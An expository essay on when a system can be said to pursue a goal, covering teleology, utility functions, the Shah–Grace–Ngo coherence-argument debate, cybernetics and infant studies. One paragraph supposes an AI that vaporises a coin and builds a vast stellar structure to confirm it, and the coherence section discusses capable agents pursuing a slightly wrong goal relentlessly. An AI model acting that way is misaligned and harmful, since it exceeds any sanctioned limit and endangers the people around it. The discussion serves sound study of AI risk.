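# When does a system pursue a goal? Judging goals from behaviour after the fact

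## What it means for a system to pursue a goal

A system pursues a goal when it acts to bring about some state of affairs. People often say this of one another, and also of animals, machines, companies, genes and AI systems. The philosophical study of such talk is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal, and it goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle. It also covers functions, aims and purposes, which Tugby's *Teleology* groups with goals because each involves some relation of means to end.

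Many of these judgements come after the event. A system has done something, the outcome is there for everyone to see, and an observer names that outcome as what the system was after. This is post-hoc goal attribution. It is often correct. It is also very easy, because any behaviour whatever fits some goal, so the mere fact that a goal fits tells an observer very little. Whether the attribution is true depends on how much the observer means by it, and four cases help to pull the possible meanings apart:

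- A river rises in the hills and reaches the sea.
- A thermostat holds a room at 20°C.
- A rat presses a lever and gets food.
- A person puts money aside every month for a house.

One could say "Its goal was to get there" about any of the four. This would be a figure of speech for the river and literally true of the person, but people disagree about the two in the middle.

### Three claims of rising strength

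In the weakest sense, saying that a system pursues a goal can mean only that it *realises* an outcome. A system realises any state of affairs that results from its behaviour, whether or not it aims at that result. A river, for example, realises both the arrival of its water at the sea and the build-up of silt.

A stronger claim is that the system is *goal-directed*, meaning that its organisation makes its behaviour tend towards one kind of outcome, from varied starting points and despite disturbance. If someone opens a window in January, a thermostat runs the heating for longer, and if guests fill the room, it turns the heating off. Tugby treats thermostats and homing missiles as standard examples because both adjust to changed conditions in ways that keep the end state achievable.

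The strongest claim is *rational pursuit*: the system acts because it wants the outcome and believes that the action serves it. The saver wants a house, believes that monthly deposits will get her one, and makes the deposits for that reason. If she stopped wanting the house, or learnt that the bank was a fraud, one would expect the deposits to stop. (Wanting and believing are not quite enough, since they also have to produce the action in the right way.)

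A rat that presses a lever and receives food brings about the delivery of food, and it is also goal-directed if it will cross the cage from any corner to reach the lever. But it may press because it wants the food and has learnt that pressing produces it, or it may press out of habit, the way people drive to their old office in the week after a move. A hungry rat would press in either case, so an ordinary session can't distinguish the two explanations. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a test that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses to do so. The experimenter makes the food unattractive and watches whether the rat still presses. If it does, it is acting from habit.

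Psychologists who study animals use "goal-directed" for the strongest claim, the one about wants and beliefs, while philosophers of biology have mostly used it for the middle one. Okasha points out that an insect flying towards a light is goal-directed by the philosophers' standard but a textbook example of what is *not* goal-directed by the psychologists'. A reader who applies a finding from one literature to the other can easily end up believing something that nobody has shown. It is safer to use "goal-directed" for the middle claim and "rational pursuit" for the strongest.

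Each claim also implies more about how the system works than the one before it, but a stronger claim can be true even if the outcome never arrives. A salmon can head for its home stream after the stream has dried up, and the saver may never buy a house. Okasha notes that humans often pursue something briefly and then drop it, so a person may have good reasons for each deposit and still be less persistent than a thermostat. Her saving counts as pursuing a goal because those reasons produce it.

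### Why the river is not simply a worse thermostat

One might object that rivers pass the test for the middle claim. Water from many springs ends up in the same sea, and when a boulder blocks the channel, the water flows around it. The water seems to tend towards one outcome from different starting points and despite disturbance.

The biologist Ernst Mayr took this objection seriously. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) complained that several definitions of teleology then in use would count a river as teleological because it flows into the ocean. He called such processes *teleomatic*, meaning that they reach their end automatically, through natural laws and outside conditions, as when hot iron cools or a dropped stone lands. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the contrasting word, *teleonomic*, in 1958 so that biologists could describe end-directed systems without implying that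 a future goal acts as a cause, though Boris Hennig has found the adjective in similar use some twenty years earlier. Pittendrigh gave no strict definition. Mayr defined the word more narrowly, calling a process teleonomic only if it owes its direction to a program, which is coded information that exists before the process starts and guides it to its end.

On Mayr's account, a migrating bird already carries information about its destination, so the future does not have to cause the present, as people had long worried. A river has no such information. Water flows to lower ground, and it reaches the sea only because the sea is usually lowest. The Okavango flows inland and ends in a swamp in the Kalahari, and no part of the river adjusts to compensate for not reaching the ocean.

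Writers still disagree about which systems are goal-directed. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, rejects the general assumption that teleology belongs only to living things. Tugby allows that the water cycle as a whole might be goal-directed, and asks why very simple physical systems should not have a low degree of goal-directedness, given that most accounts already allow degrees. Mayr once extended "teleonomic" to artefacts such as loaded dice, but later decided that artefacts, which would include thermostats, are only analogues of teleonomic systems. This seems right for dice, but for thermostats it is hard to reconcile with his own definition of a program as something material that exists beforehand and leads a process to its goal, whatever its origin. A thermostat's dial setting and wiring come close to meeting that definition.

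Okasha has a more basic doubt about whether the middle claim picks out one kind of thing. A tadpole becoming a frog, a body holding its temperature and a salmon finding its stream work by quite different mechanisms, and a biologist can't learn how one works by studying another. Perhaps all they have in common is that they strike human observers as similar to somebody trying to do something. He thinks the best hope for a real common feature is an inner state that represents the end state and helps to produce the behaviour, but he leaves open whether every case has one. The middle claim can still be useful, because whether a thermostat returns the room to 20°C after someone opens a window is a fact about the thermostat, whatever other systems are also called goal-directed. But Okasha's doubt is a reason not to infer that two systems are alike inside just because both have that label.

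### The system's own goal, and three things people mistake for it

**Function.** The function of a thing is what it contributes to something larger, or what explains why it is there. As Tugby remarks, a coat peg has a function but no goal; it is far too simple to have one. A stag's antlers also have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what they are trying to achieve. In biology, function is usually explained by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes accounts of this kind, in which a trait's function explains why the trait exists or persists in a population, without appeal to anyone's intentions.

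A system's goal can differ from its function. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and experiments with artificial lights indicate that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. The movement probably evolved because of a benefit correlated with light level, such as avoiding predators. Someone who inferred the goal from that benefit would expect the plankton to respond to predators, and would wrongly predict the results of the experiments.

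Engineers build thermostats to keep rooms comfortable and householders install them to save money, but neither purpose is a fact about how the device behaves. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat will hold the sensor at 20°C while the rest of the room sits at 16°C. The designer's purpose has then failed, although the device is behaving as it always does. A system that depends on people can still have a goal of its own. A homing missile needs somebody to program and launch it, but on the cybernetic analysis, which grew out of work on self-correcting machines in the 1940s, its goal-directedness lies largely in its own behaviour. Tugby describes this analysis but argues that patterns of behaviour are not enough. He grounds many cases of goal-directedness in powers, which he takes to be real, present properties of things.

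A process can reach an end state without having a goal. Mayr complained that writers had used *telos* for both a goal and a mere termination, so that one could call the end of the rain the *telos* of a rainstorm, or day the *telos* of night. An observer identifies this kind of end state afterwards, by looking at where the process stopped. One critic had argued that a stone is programmed to fall because one can predict that it will. Mayr replied that, by this reasoning, a stone that falls in the mountains and kills a person was programmed to kill.

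The example of the stone matters because anyone who attributes a goal after the fact already knows the result. The more striking the result, the more naturally people treat it as the purpose of everything that led to it.

### Policies and utility functions

Formal work on goals relies on two further terms, and both are simpler than they sound.

A system's *policy* is the rule for what it does in each situation, whether or not it wants anything. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 20°C and off otherwise. A policy can include chance, as with a rat that presses a lever nine times out of ten when a light comes on.

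A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories of events, giving higher numbers to preferable ones. Suppose the saver assigns 10 to buying the house, 2 to a summer holiday, 12 to both and 0 to neither. She thinks paying for the holiday would cut her chance of buying the house from 80% to 50%. Staying at home is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and going away is worth 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7, so she stays at home. She will skip the holiday whenever it would lower her chance of buying the house by more than 20 percentage points, and take it whenever it would lower her chance by less. This rule is a policy, and it follows from her utility function together with her beliefs about the odds.

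An observer has to work in the other direction. They see only part of the policy, in whatever situations happened to arise, and try to infer the utilities and beliefs behind it, though there may not be any. We can easily write down a utility function for the thermostat, such as one point for every minute the room is within half a degree of 20°C, but doing so does not give the thermostat a preference.

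### Why it matters which claim is true

Attributing a goal to a system is useful in practice because it helps predict what the system will do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, which a record of past outcomes does not. If the saver's bank closes its local branch and her standing order lapses, an observer who knows only that she moves £500 on the first of each month cannot predict what she will do next, but one who knows that she wants to buy a house would expect her to open an account elsewhere, and probably to make larger payments if prices rise. A mistaken attribution therefore misleads when conditions change. Someone who believed that the river was trying to reach the sea, for example, would expect it to find a way back after a landslide had turned it inland.

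Blame may also depend on whether a system pursues a goal. A stone can kill a hiker because frost loosened it, because a climber kicked it by accident, or because somebody above wanted the hiker dead. Most people would judge these cases very differently, largely because of what someone wanted and believed. Whether moral concern also depends on pursuing goals is less settled. On some views, a being can be wronged only if it has desires that others can frustrate, so the question of whether the rat pursues a goal would matter morally, while the same question about the thermostat would not. On other views, it must be able to feel, and even rational pursuit of a goal would not be enough.

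To judge a particular case, we can ask the questions in the following order. It runs roughly from questions we can answer by watching the system to those we can answer only by examining its internals.

1. Does the outcome survive disturbance? If a small change in conditions is enough to lose it, the system probably did no more than realise it.
2. Does assuming a goal improve prediction, compared with a plain description of the mechanism? For the thermostat the gain is slight, because the mechanism is so short to describe.
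3. Which goal is it? The thermostat by the lamp could be regulating the room or the sensor, and until somebody moved the lamp the two looked identical.
4. Does the system act on beliefs and desires? This is the question that the hungry rat leaves open.
5. What is inside it? Two systems can behave alike in every situation anyone has tried and still work differently, and the difference may show in the next one.

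## Why a goal can be found for any behaviour

Whatever a system does, its behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to the complete history of what happened, including every action the system took, and 0 to every other possible history. The system's actions led to the history with utility 1, so no other behaviour could have scored higher.

This works for the saver, for a river, and for a man who falls down the stairs. By this account, the man wanted to fall exactly as he did and to get the bruises he got. The utility function only repeats the behaviour and assigns it a number, so nobody could have written it down until the behaviour was over.

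One might hope that knowing more would help. Suppose an observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would have done in situations that never came up. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a version of the proof that covers this case too. In each situation, the system scores a point for doing what its policy prescribes there and nothing for doing anything else. Following the policy earns a point at every step, and no other policy can beat that. (Two details need care. If a wrong action could keep the system running for longer, it might pick up extra points later, so the first departure has to cancel all the points after it. And if the policy involves chance, every action it might take has to earn the point.)

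It is even easier to give every history the same utility, which makes all behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out, from a system's behaviour, what reward it is maximising. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, so Ng and Russell had to add further conditions to get a useful answer. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes seems to have no goal at all, which is a reason to exclude the constant function. That reason doesn't apply to the function in the first proof, which gives one history a higher utility than the rest.

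### Three steps left or right

A small example shows how much an observer learns from being told that a system has a goal. A toy robot starts at 0 on a number line and takes three steps of one unit, each to the left or right. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. One ends at −3, three at −1, three at +1 and one at +3.

Suppose the robot goes right, left, right, and stops at +1. The goal "go right, left, right" fits this behaviour perfectly, just as "go left, left, left" would have fitted if it had gone left three times. For each of the eight possible histories, there is a utility function that only that history maximises, so someone who hears only that the robot has a goal can't rule out any of them.

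We can measure this in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of possibilities. If all eight histories were equally likely to begin with, and a goal leaves *n* of them open, learning the goal gives log₂(8/*n*) bits.

| What the observer learns before the run | Histories left open | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has some goal or other | 8 | 0 bits |
| Its goal is to end at +1, and it will succeed | 3 | about 1.4 bits |
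| Its goal is to end at +3, and it will succeed | 1 | 3 bits |

It matters that the observer names the goal before the run. An observer who waits for the robot to stop and then says its goal was to end there has learnt nothing about that run, even though "end at +1" is a sensible goal. The robot had to stop somewhere, and the observer would have named whichever place it stopped.

But the same announcement implies a prediction about the next run. If the robot is stepping at random, it will end at +1 with probability 3/8, and it will do so on three further runs in a row with probability 27/512, or about 5%. If the observer had named +3, the probability of three further matches would be 1/512. A goal picked with hindsight can therefore still gain support from later runs, and it gains support faster if fewer histories would satisfy it.

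It would be a mistake to conclude from the proof that all attributions are equally good. "Go right, left, right" and "end at +1" fit the first run equally well, but if the robot goes right, right, left on the second, only "end at +1" survives. What the proof does establish is that a perfect fit with past behaviour is no evidence of a goal when the observer was free to choose any goal at all. Something besides fit has to separate good attributions from bad ones. (Even sensible goals can be hard to tell apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't pin down the reward.)

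One possible test is how much of the behaviour has nothing to do with the supposed goal. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, illustrates this with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. Starting from one black cell, the automaton known as rule 254 produces a solid black triangle that grows at a steady rate. Rule 30 also produces a steadily growing pattern, but fills it with intricate, irregular detail. Uniform growth is a much more plausible purpose for rule 254, because rule 30 does so much else. As Wolfram concedes, engineers rarely build the smallest device that does a job, so a system may have a purpose and still do a lot that is irrelevant to it.

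### Coherence arguments

The proof became a point of dispute in AI safety because of a family of arguments about how very capable agents must behave. These *coherence arguments* start from results like the one that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility:

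- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.

An agent that breaks the conditions seems open to exploitation. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go to Berkeley, and $50 more to return to San Francisco, ending up where she started but $150 poorer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any failure of this sort that humans could spot in advance, so a very capable agent should look to us like a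 maximiser of expected utility. It takes a further step to conclude that such an agent will pursue some goal relentlessly, which would be dangerous if the goal were even slightly wrong.

Shah objects to this last step. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, then knowing that an AI system maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do. He gives the examples of a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. All of them maximise some utility function, but none of them seems to pursue a goal. Shah thinks such an agent could in principle be intelligent, since it might understand the world very well and never act on what it knows. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a claim about the people who build AI systems, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

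The traveller is a counterexample to the proof only if no preferences could make sense of her behaviour. Ngo argues that this depends on what she is allowed to have preferences about. If she can have preferences about whole histories, which he calls world-trajectories, she may simply like going round in a circle, as people on sightseeing trips do. If she can only have preferences about snapshots of the world at one instant, her spending does look self-defeating. But no coherence theorem requires preferences to be about snapshots, and the restriction would exclude goals that people really have. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot contains enough information to settle whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false.

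Even restricting goals to snapshots doesn't quite show that the traveller is incoherent. She comes home older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip, so she is never in exactly the same state twice. An observer who calls her incoherent has to decide that these differences don't count. Ngo later added a note that he no longer trusted his two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument. The toy robot example supports that argument. "End at +1" was informative because the observer had agreed to consider only goals about the final position, based on a judgement about which goals are worth considering.

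Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two replies to Shah. First, Shah argues about what is logically possible, but the practical question is what is likely. Coherence may not rule out twitching robots, but it could still make them rarer. Second, a system can look coherent from the outside without being coherent on the inside. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave.

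An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But suppose that it has separate preferences for gym access and for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. Its designers have a similar reason to change it, and less wasteful rivals may replace it. Grace guesses that a system under these pressures will usually end up with a more consistent version of what it already wanted, and only rarely with a bizarre preference for one exact history. Becoming more consistent in this way would make it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

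Shah accepted much of this in the comments on Grace's post. He had been arguing against the inference from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He agreed that if a system already cares about something, there is a sensible argument that it will come to pursue that thing more consistently, though neither of them knew how far the argument goes. So little is left to dispute on the logical question. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary that Shah approved, Grace grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

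Ngo objected that Grace's argument requires preferences that exist inside the system, separately from its behaviour, and that she never explains what these are. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection to real health, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress.

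This is a fair complaint about the general theory, but in some cases it is clear enough what is happening inside a system. Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the view. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but anyone who could hear the couples talking would make different predictions about them.

Other critics dispute different steps. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies the starting premise that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy (one that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats). Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses the important question of whether "it maximises utility" is the *best* explanation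 of the behaviour. Daniel Dennett answers trivial attributions in a similar way.

### The same problem about computation

Philosophers had already made a very similar argument about computers. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. A little later, John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern of molecules in it must have the right structure.

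Putnam's construction can match a rock to a machine that passes through states A, B and A again. Suppose the rock sits in a field for an hour. Its exact physical condition is always changing slightly, so it never repeats. We can use "A" for any condition the rock was in during the first or last twenty minutes, and "B" for any condition during the middle twenty. Under these labels, the rock also went through A, B and A. As with the man on the stairs, the interpreter created the match by choosing labels after the event to fit what happened.

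The usual reply is that a system implements a computation only if it would also have given the right outputs for other inputs. A pocket calculator that shows 12 for 7 + 5 would have shown 13 for 7 + 6. An interpreter can label the wall's molecules so that they "added" 7 and 5, but that labelling gives no reason to expect that the wall would have added any other numbers.

David Chalmers developed this reply in the 1990s and found that it was not enough on its own. If a machine takes no input, a rock with a clock and a dial attached can meet the requirement about cases that never occur, so the requirement is still far too easy to meet. He therefore also required that the object have separate parts that affect one another in the way the program specifies.

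The argument about goals needs the same two repairs as the argument in this debate. The first is to ask what the system would have done in other situations. This rules out a utility function that rewards only the one history that occurred, since that function gives no guidance from any other starting point. It doesn't rule out Shah's construction, which awards a point for the prescribed action in every situation, actual or not. To rule that out too, an observer has to limit what counts as a goal, for instance by not allowing it to be a list of the system's own actions.

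### Why people see goals so readily

People rarely have a utility function in mind when they say "it wanted to get there", so why they attribute goals to systems needs a separate explanation. Wolfram suggests that we describe a system by its purpose when this seems simpler than describing its mechanism, and that we do so even for physical systems that settle into their lowest energy state. But people also see goals where the mechanism would be simple to describe, and they start doing this very young.

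In a study published in 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a silent film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The other 33 wrote about living things, usually people, although two saw birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, the large triangle is a bully who fights the small one and chases the disc around a house.

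The students saw a real pattern in the movements, but Heider and Simmel had put it there. The triangle can't respond to anything and would make the same movements wherever the disc went, so it chases the disc only in the sense that the wall runs WordStar. The students' fluent stories are good evidence of how little it takes for people to attribute a goal, but they are no evidence about whether the triangle has one.

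György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) tested whether one-year-olds do something similar, using the fact that infants look longer at what they don't expect. One group of twelve-month-olds watched an animation repeatedly until they lost interest. In it, a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a block between them. A second group saw the same jump with the block out of the way, so the jump was unnecessary.

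Then the experimenters took the block away and showed both groups two films. In one, the small circle made its old jump over the empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. Infants who had seen the block in the way looked longer at the old jump, although they had watched it many times and had never seen the straight path. This can't have been just because the jump was more interesting, since the other group showed no such difference. In a 1999 follow-up, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues found the same effect at nine months but not at six.

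These infants did better than the observer who waits for the robot to stop. They seem to have assumed that the circle was heading for the large circle by the shortest open route, so they had an expectation about a scene they had never watched. If they had assumed that its goal was to make that particular jump, that would have fitted the first film just as well, but they would have expected the wrong thing in the second.

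A study by Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) supports the same conclusion, but its result is easier to explain without goals. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, as if they had understood that she used her head because her hands were busy. Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) suggested instead that infants find the movement easier to copy from an adult whose hands are resting on the table, because they have to lean on their own hands to bend down that far. This explanation doesn't apply to the result with the circles, where the infants had nothing to copy.

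## Does the system still reach the outcome when disturbed?

The triangle in Heider and Simmel's film would have made the same movements wherever the disc went. An observer can check whether a real system's movements are fixed in this way by starting it from somewhere else or blocking its path, then seeing whether it still reaches the outcome. A fixed sequence of movements will usually miss the outcome once conditions change, but a goal-directed system will compensate if the change isn't too large.

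The idea behind this test came from wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as the work of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and some other state. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then proposed studying purpose through an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its inner structure.

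"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else in space or time. The paper acknowledges that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relies on examples. A clock serves a purpose, but it doesn't move towards a final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but people can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself because it works by *negative feedback*. It uses signals from the target to measure how far off course it is, and steers to reduce that error.

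Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe aimed behaviour that has no feedback once it starts. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that it can't adjust to anything it sees after the strike begins. The snake can hit frogs in many different positions, but it should miss one that jumps just after the strike begins. Handling different starting conditions and handling interference are therefore separate abilities, and an observer has to test for both.

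### Plasticity and persistence

From the 1940s onwards, E. S. Russell, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed these ideas into what Nagel called the system-property theory of goal-directedness. Others call it the cybernetic theory. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out its two main definitions:

- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
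- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if, whenever a disturbance within a certain range occurs, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Opening a window for ten seconds therefore doesn't test a thermostat, because the room would have stayed near 20°C anyway. To find out whether an hour with the window open is a fair test, one could lock the heating at its current output and see how cold the room gets.

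Braithwaite used *variancy* to mean the range of conditions in which a system reaches its goal. He counted a system as plastic even if that range included only two different sets of conditions. Sommerhoff counted a response as adapted only if it suited the circumstances and if, had the circumstances been different within limits, the response would have changed to suit them.

Nagel gives the most formal version, and one of his examples is the water in a mammal's blood. The blood is normally about 90% water (state G). The kidneys take water out of it and the muscles release water into it. If the kidneys began to take out more and nothing else changed, the blood would leave G. Nagel calls a change of this kind a *primary variation*. In fact, when the kidneys take out more water, the muscles release more, and the blood stays close to 90% water. A system is *directively organised* towards G if,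 for some range of primary variations, its parts change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. The wider this range, the more directively organised the system is. The definition also covers changes from outside, such as the animal drinking.

This definition doesn't refer to wants or purposes. Nagel hoped to show that scientists could in principle replace all talk of goals with descriptions of mechanisms, and keep the word "goal" as a convenience.

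### How small was the target?

Suppose a small wheeled device runs on a workshop floor, and an observer has said in advance that its target is a mat covering 5% of the floor. Somebody puts the device down at a random spot, switches it on and waits for it to stop. They do this 100 times, and it stops on the mat 98 times.

If its stopping place had nothing to do with the mat, we would expect about five hits, and the probability of 98 or more would be less than 1 in 10¹²³. So it wasn't luck. The result also excludes most fixed routines, such as "drive two metres north and turn left", because from random starts these would scatter the device across the floor. (If the mat lies in a corner, "drive north to the wall, then west to the next wall" would work from anywhere, with the walls doing the steering.)

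So far this shows only plasticity. To test for persistence, somebody could pick the device up halfway through each run and put it down facing the wrong way. Suppose it still reaches the mat 95 times in 100, but only 6 times in 100 when its sensors are covered during the same test. The low success rate with covered sensors shows that turning the device round was a disturbance, and the difference between the two rates shows that the device uses its sensors to compensate.

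*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a way to measure how small a target a system has hit. Yudkowsky's measure, *optimisation power*, is calculated by ranking the possible outcomes by preference, finding the share that are at least as good as the actual outcome, and taking log₂(1/share). For the mat, this is log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. A device that always stopped on a central patch covering 1% of the floor would score about 6.6 bits. The arithmetic is the same as for the robot on the number line, but here it measures how improbable the success would have been if nothing had been steering.

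The figure depends heavily on what would have happened without steering. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by assuming a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action. If the floor slopes, so that a switched-off device rolls onto the mat 60% of the time, reaching the mat scores only about 0.7 bits.

The score in bits also doesn't measure reliability or effort. A device that reaches the mat once by accident scores 4.3 bits for that run, the same as one that gets there every time. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI scores only about one bit, even though it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to power a search for any sign that the coin survived.

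A coin that lands heads 30 times in a row scores 30 bits if heads is the preferred result. Yudkowsky sees no need to suppose that the coin wants to land heads, because we can just say that it always does. A high score shows that something other than chance produced the result, but the cause could be a weighted coin rather than a goal.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom, and it returns there if pushed. By the definitions above, it is both plastic and persistent, but hardly anybody thinks it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because pendulums and many other systems that settle into a steady state also meet both definitions. Nagel conceded that if meeting them were enough, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

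Counting bits doesn't settle whether the ball pursues a goal, because the count depends on what we compare the ball with. Reaching the bottom means hitting a small target if the ball might have lain anywhere in the bowl, but it counts for zero bits if we compare it with what balls in bowls do by default.

Nagel tried to exclude the ball in the bowl by requiring the relevant variables to be *independent*, meaning that any value of one can occur with any value of the others at the same moment. His model was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, and when it runs too fast they swing outwards and reduce the steam. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The two are linked only because an engineer connected them, whereas the laws of motion fix how hard the ball is pushed back at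 each distance from the bottom of the bowl.

It is less clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau works through the possibilities:

- *Any two variables that govern the system.* This lets in a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature.
- *Two restoring forces.* This lets in a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath.
- *Two restoring forces that are also coordinated.* This excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the blood.
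- *The disturbance and the compensation.* This excludes any system that compensates well, because compensating well means matching the disturbance.

Nagel's final version therefore made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. But smashing the bowl has much the same effect as unhitching the governor, since the ball can then lie anywhere with nothing to push it back. So the bowl was bringing about the match, and the ball counts as pursuing a goal after all. One could reply that an unhitched governor still has arms, which can stand at any angle, whereas a smashed bowl has no restoring force left to vary, but that is a small difference to base the whole distinction on. Bedau thinks the mistake is to look for a purely descriptive condition that leaves out value.

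Nagel came to doubt that there is always an objective line between goal-directed systems and others. In a passage that Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that physicists before Newton thought even falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed. He leaves open whether the modern classification always reflects how the systems are organised.

The other option is to count the ball as pursuing a goal, but only to a small degree. Tugby leans this way, since plasticity and persistence come in degrees. The ball recovers from a flick but stays on the table if someone lifts it out and puts it there, whereas a homing missile can follow a target through a series of turns. Bedau objects that a faulty system would then be directed at the wrong goal. A thermostat with a bent sensor might hold the room at 11°C against every disturbance, and we would have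 to call 11°C its goal. For a thermostat this seems acceptable, as it did for the one beside the lamp. Degrees also suit an observer better than a yes-or-no verdict, because the observer can report which disturbances they tried, how large these were and how often the system recovered.

Rosenblueth and Wiener took a similar line in 1950, when they replied to the philosopher Richard Taylor's criticism of their theory in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Taylor had given the example of a pendulum, which returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. According to Tugby, they accepted that quite simple things can be goal-directed, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. (In 1943 they had used an ordinary roulette wheel as their example of a machine designed to have no purpose.) They also denied that a machine's purpose is merely its designer's, since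 a weapon might persistently pursue people whom its designer never meant to kill. They argued that claims about a system's goal can be tested by putting the system in different situations.

### Outcomes that never arrive

In a rejoinder published the same year, Taylor raised the harder problem that a system can be directed at something that isn't there. Chemists might spend years looking for an element that doesn't exist. They can't reach it by any route, let alone several, and they can't receive signals from it.

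A system can also pursue a goal and fail to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves described a machine that steers towards a moving light but corrects too strongly. It overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and finally misses. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is clearly trying to drink, but an observer who counted only successes would not detect this.

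The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this point in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). If we attribute goals on the strength of past successes, we have nothing to go on when there are none. One of his examples is a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. (Another, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole, shows that failure also makes it hard to tell which goal an animal has.)

The obvious fix is to consider what the dog would have done if the door had opened. It would have gone out, and perhaps that makes its pawing an attempt to escape. On this view, a system can be goal-directed without ever succeeding, as long as it *would* reach the outcome in suitable conditions.

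Tugby thinks this repair fails. In one of his examples, he adds a hard frost outside the cave. If the door had opened, the dog would have felt the cold and decided to stay. So it is false that the dog would have gone out, even though it was trying to.

In his second work on the subject, Tugby shows that philosophers had the same trouble when they tried to define dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble, by what would happen in certain conditions. Suppose a wire is live, but a machine will cut the power the instant anything touches it. No current would flow on contact, yet the wire is live now. Similarly, the frost would make the dog fail the test for having a goal, even though the dog has one.

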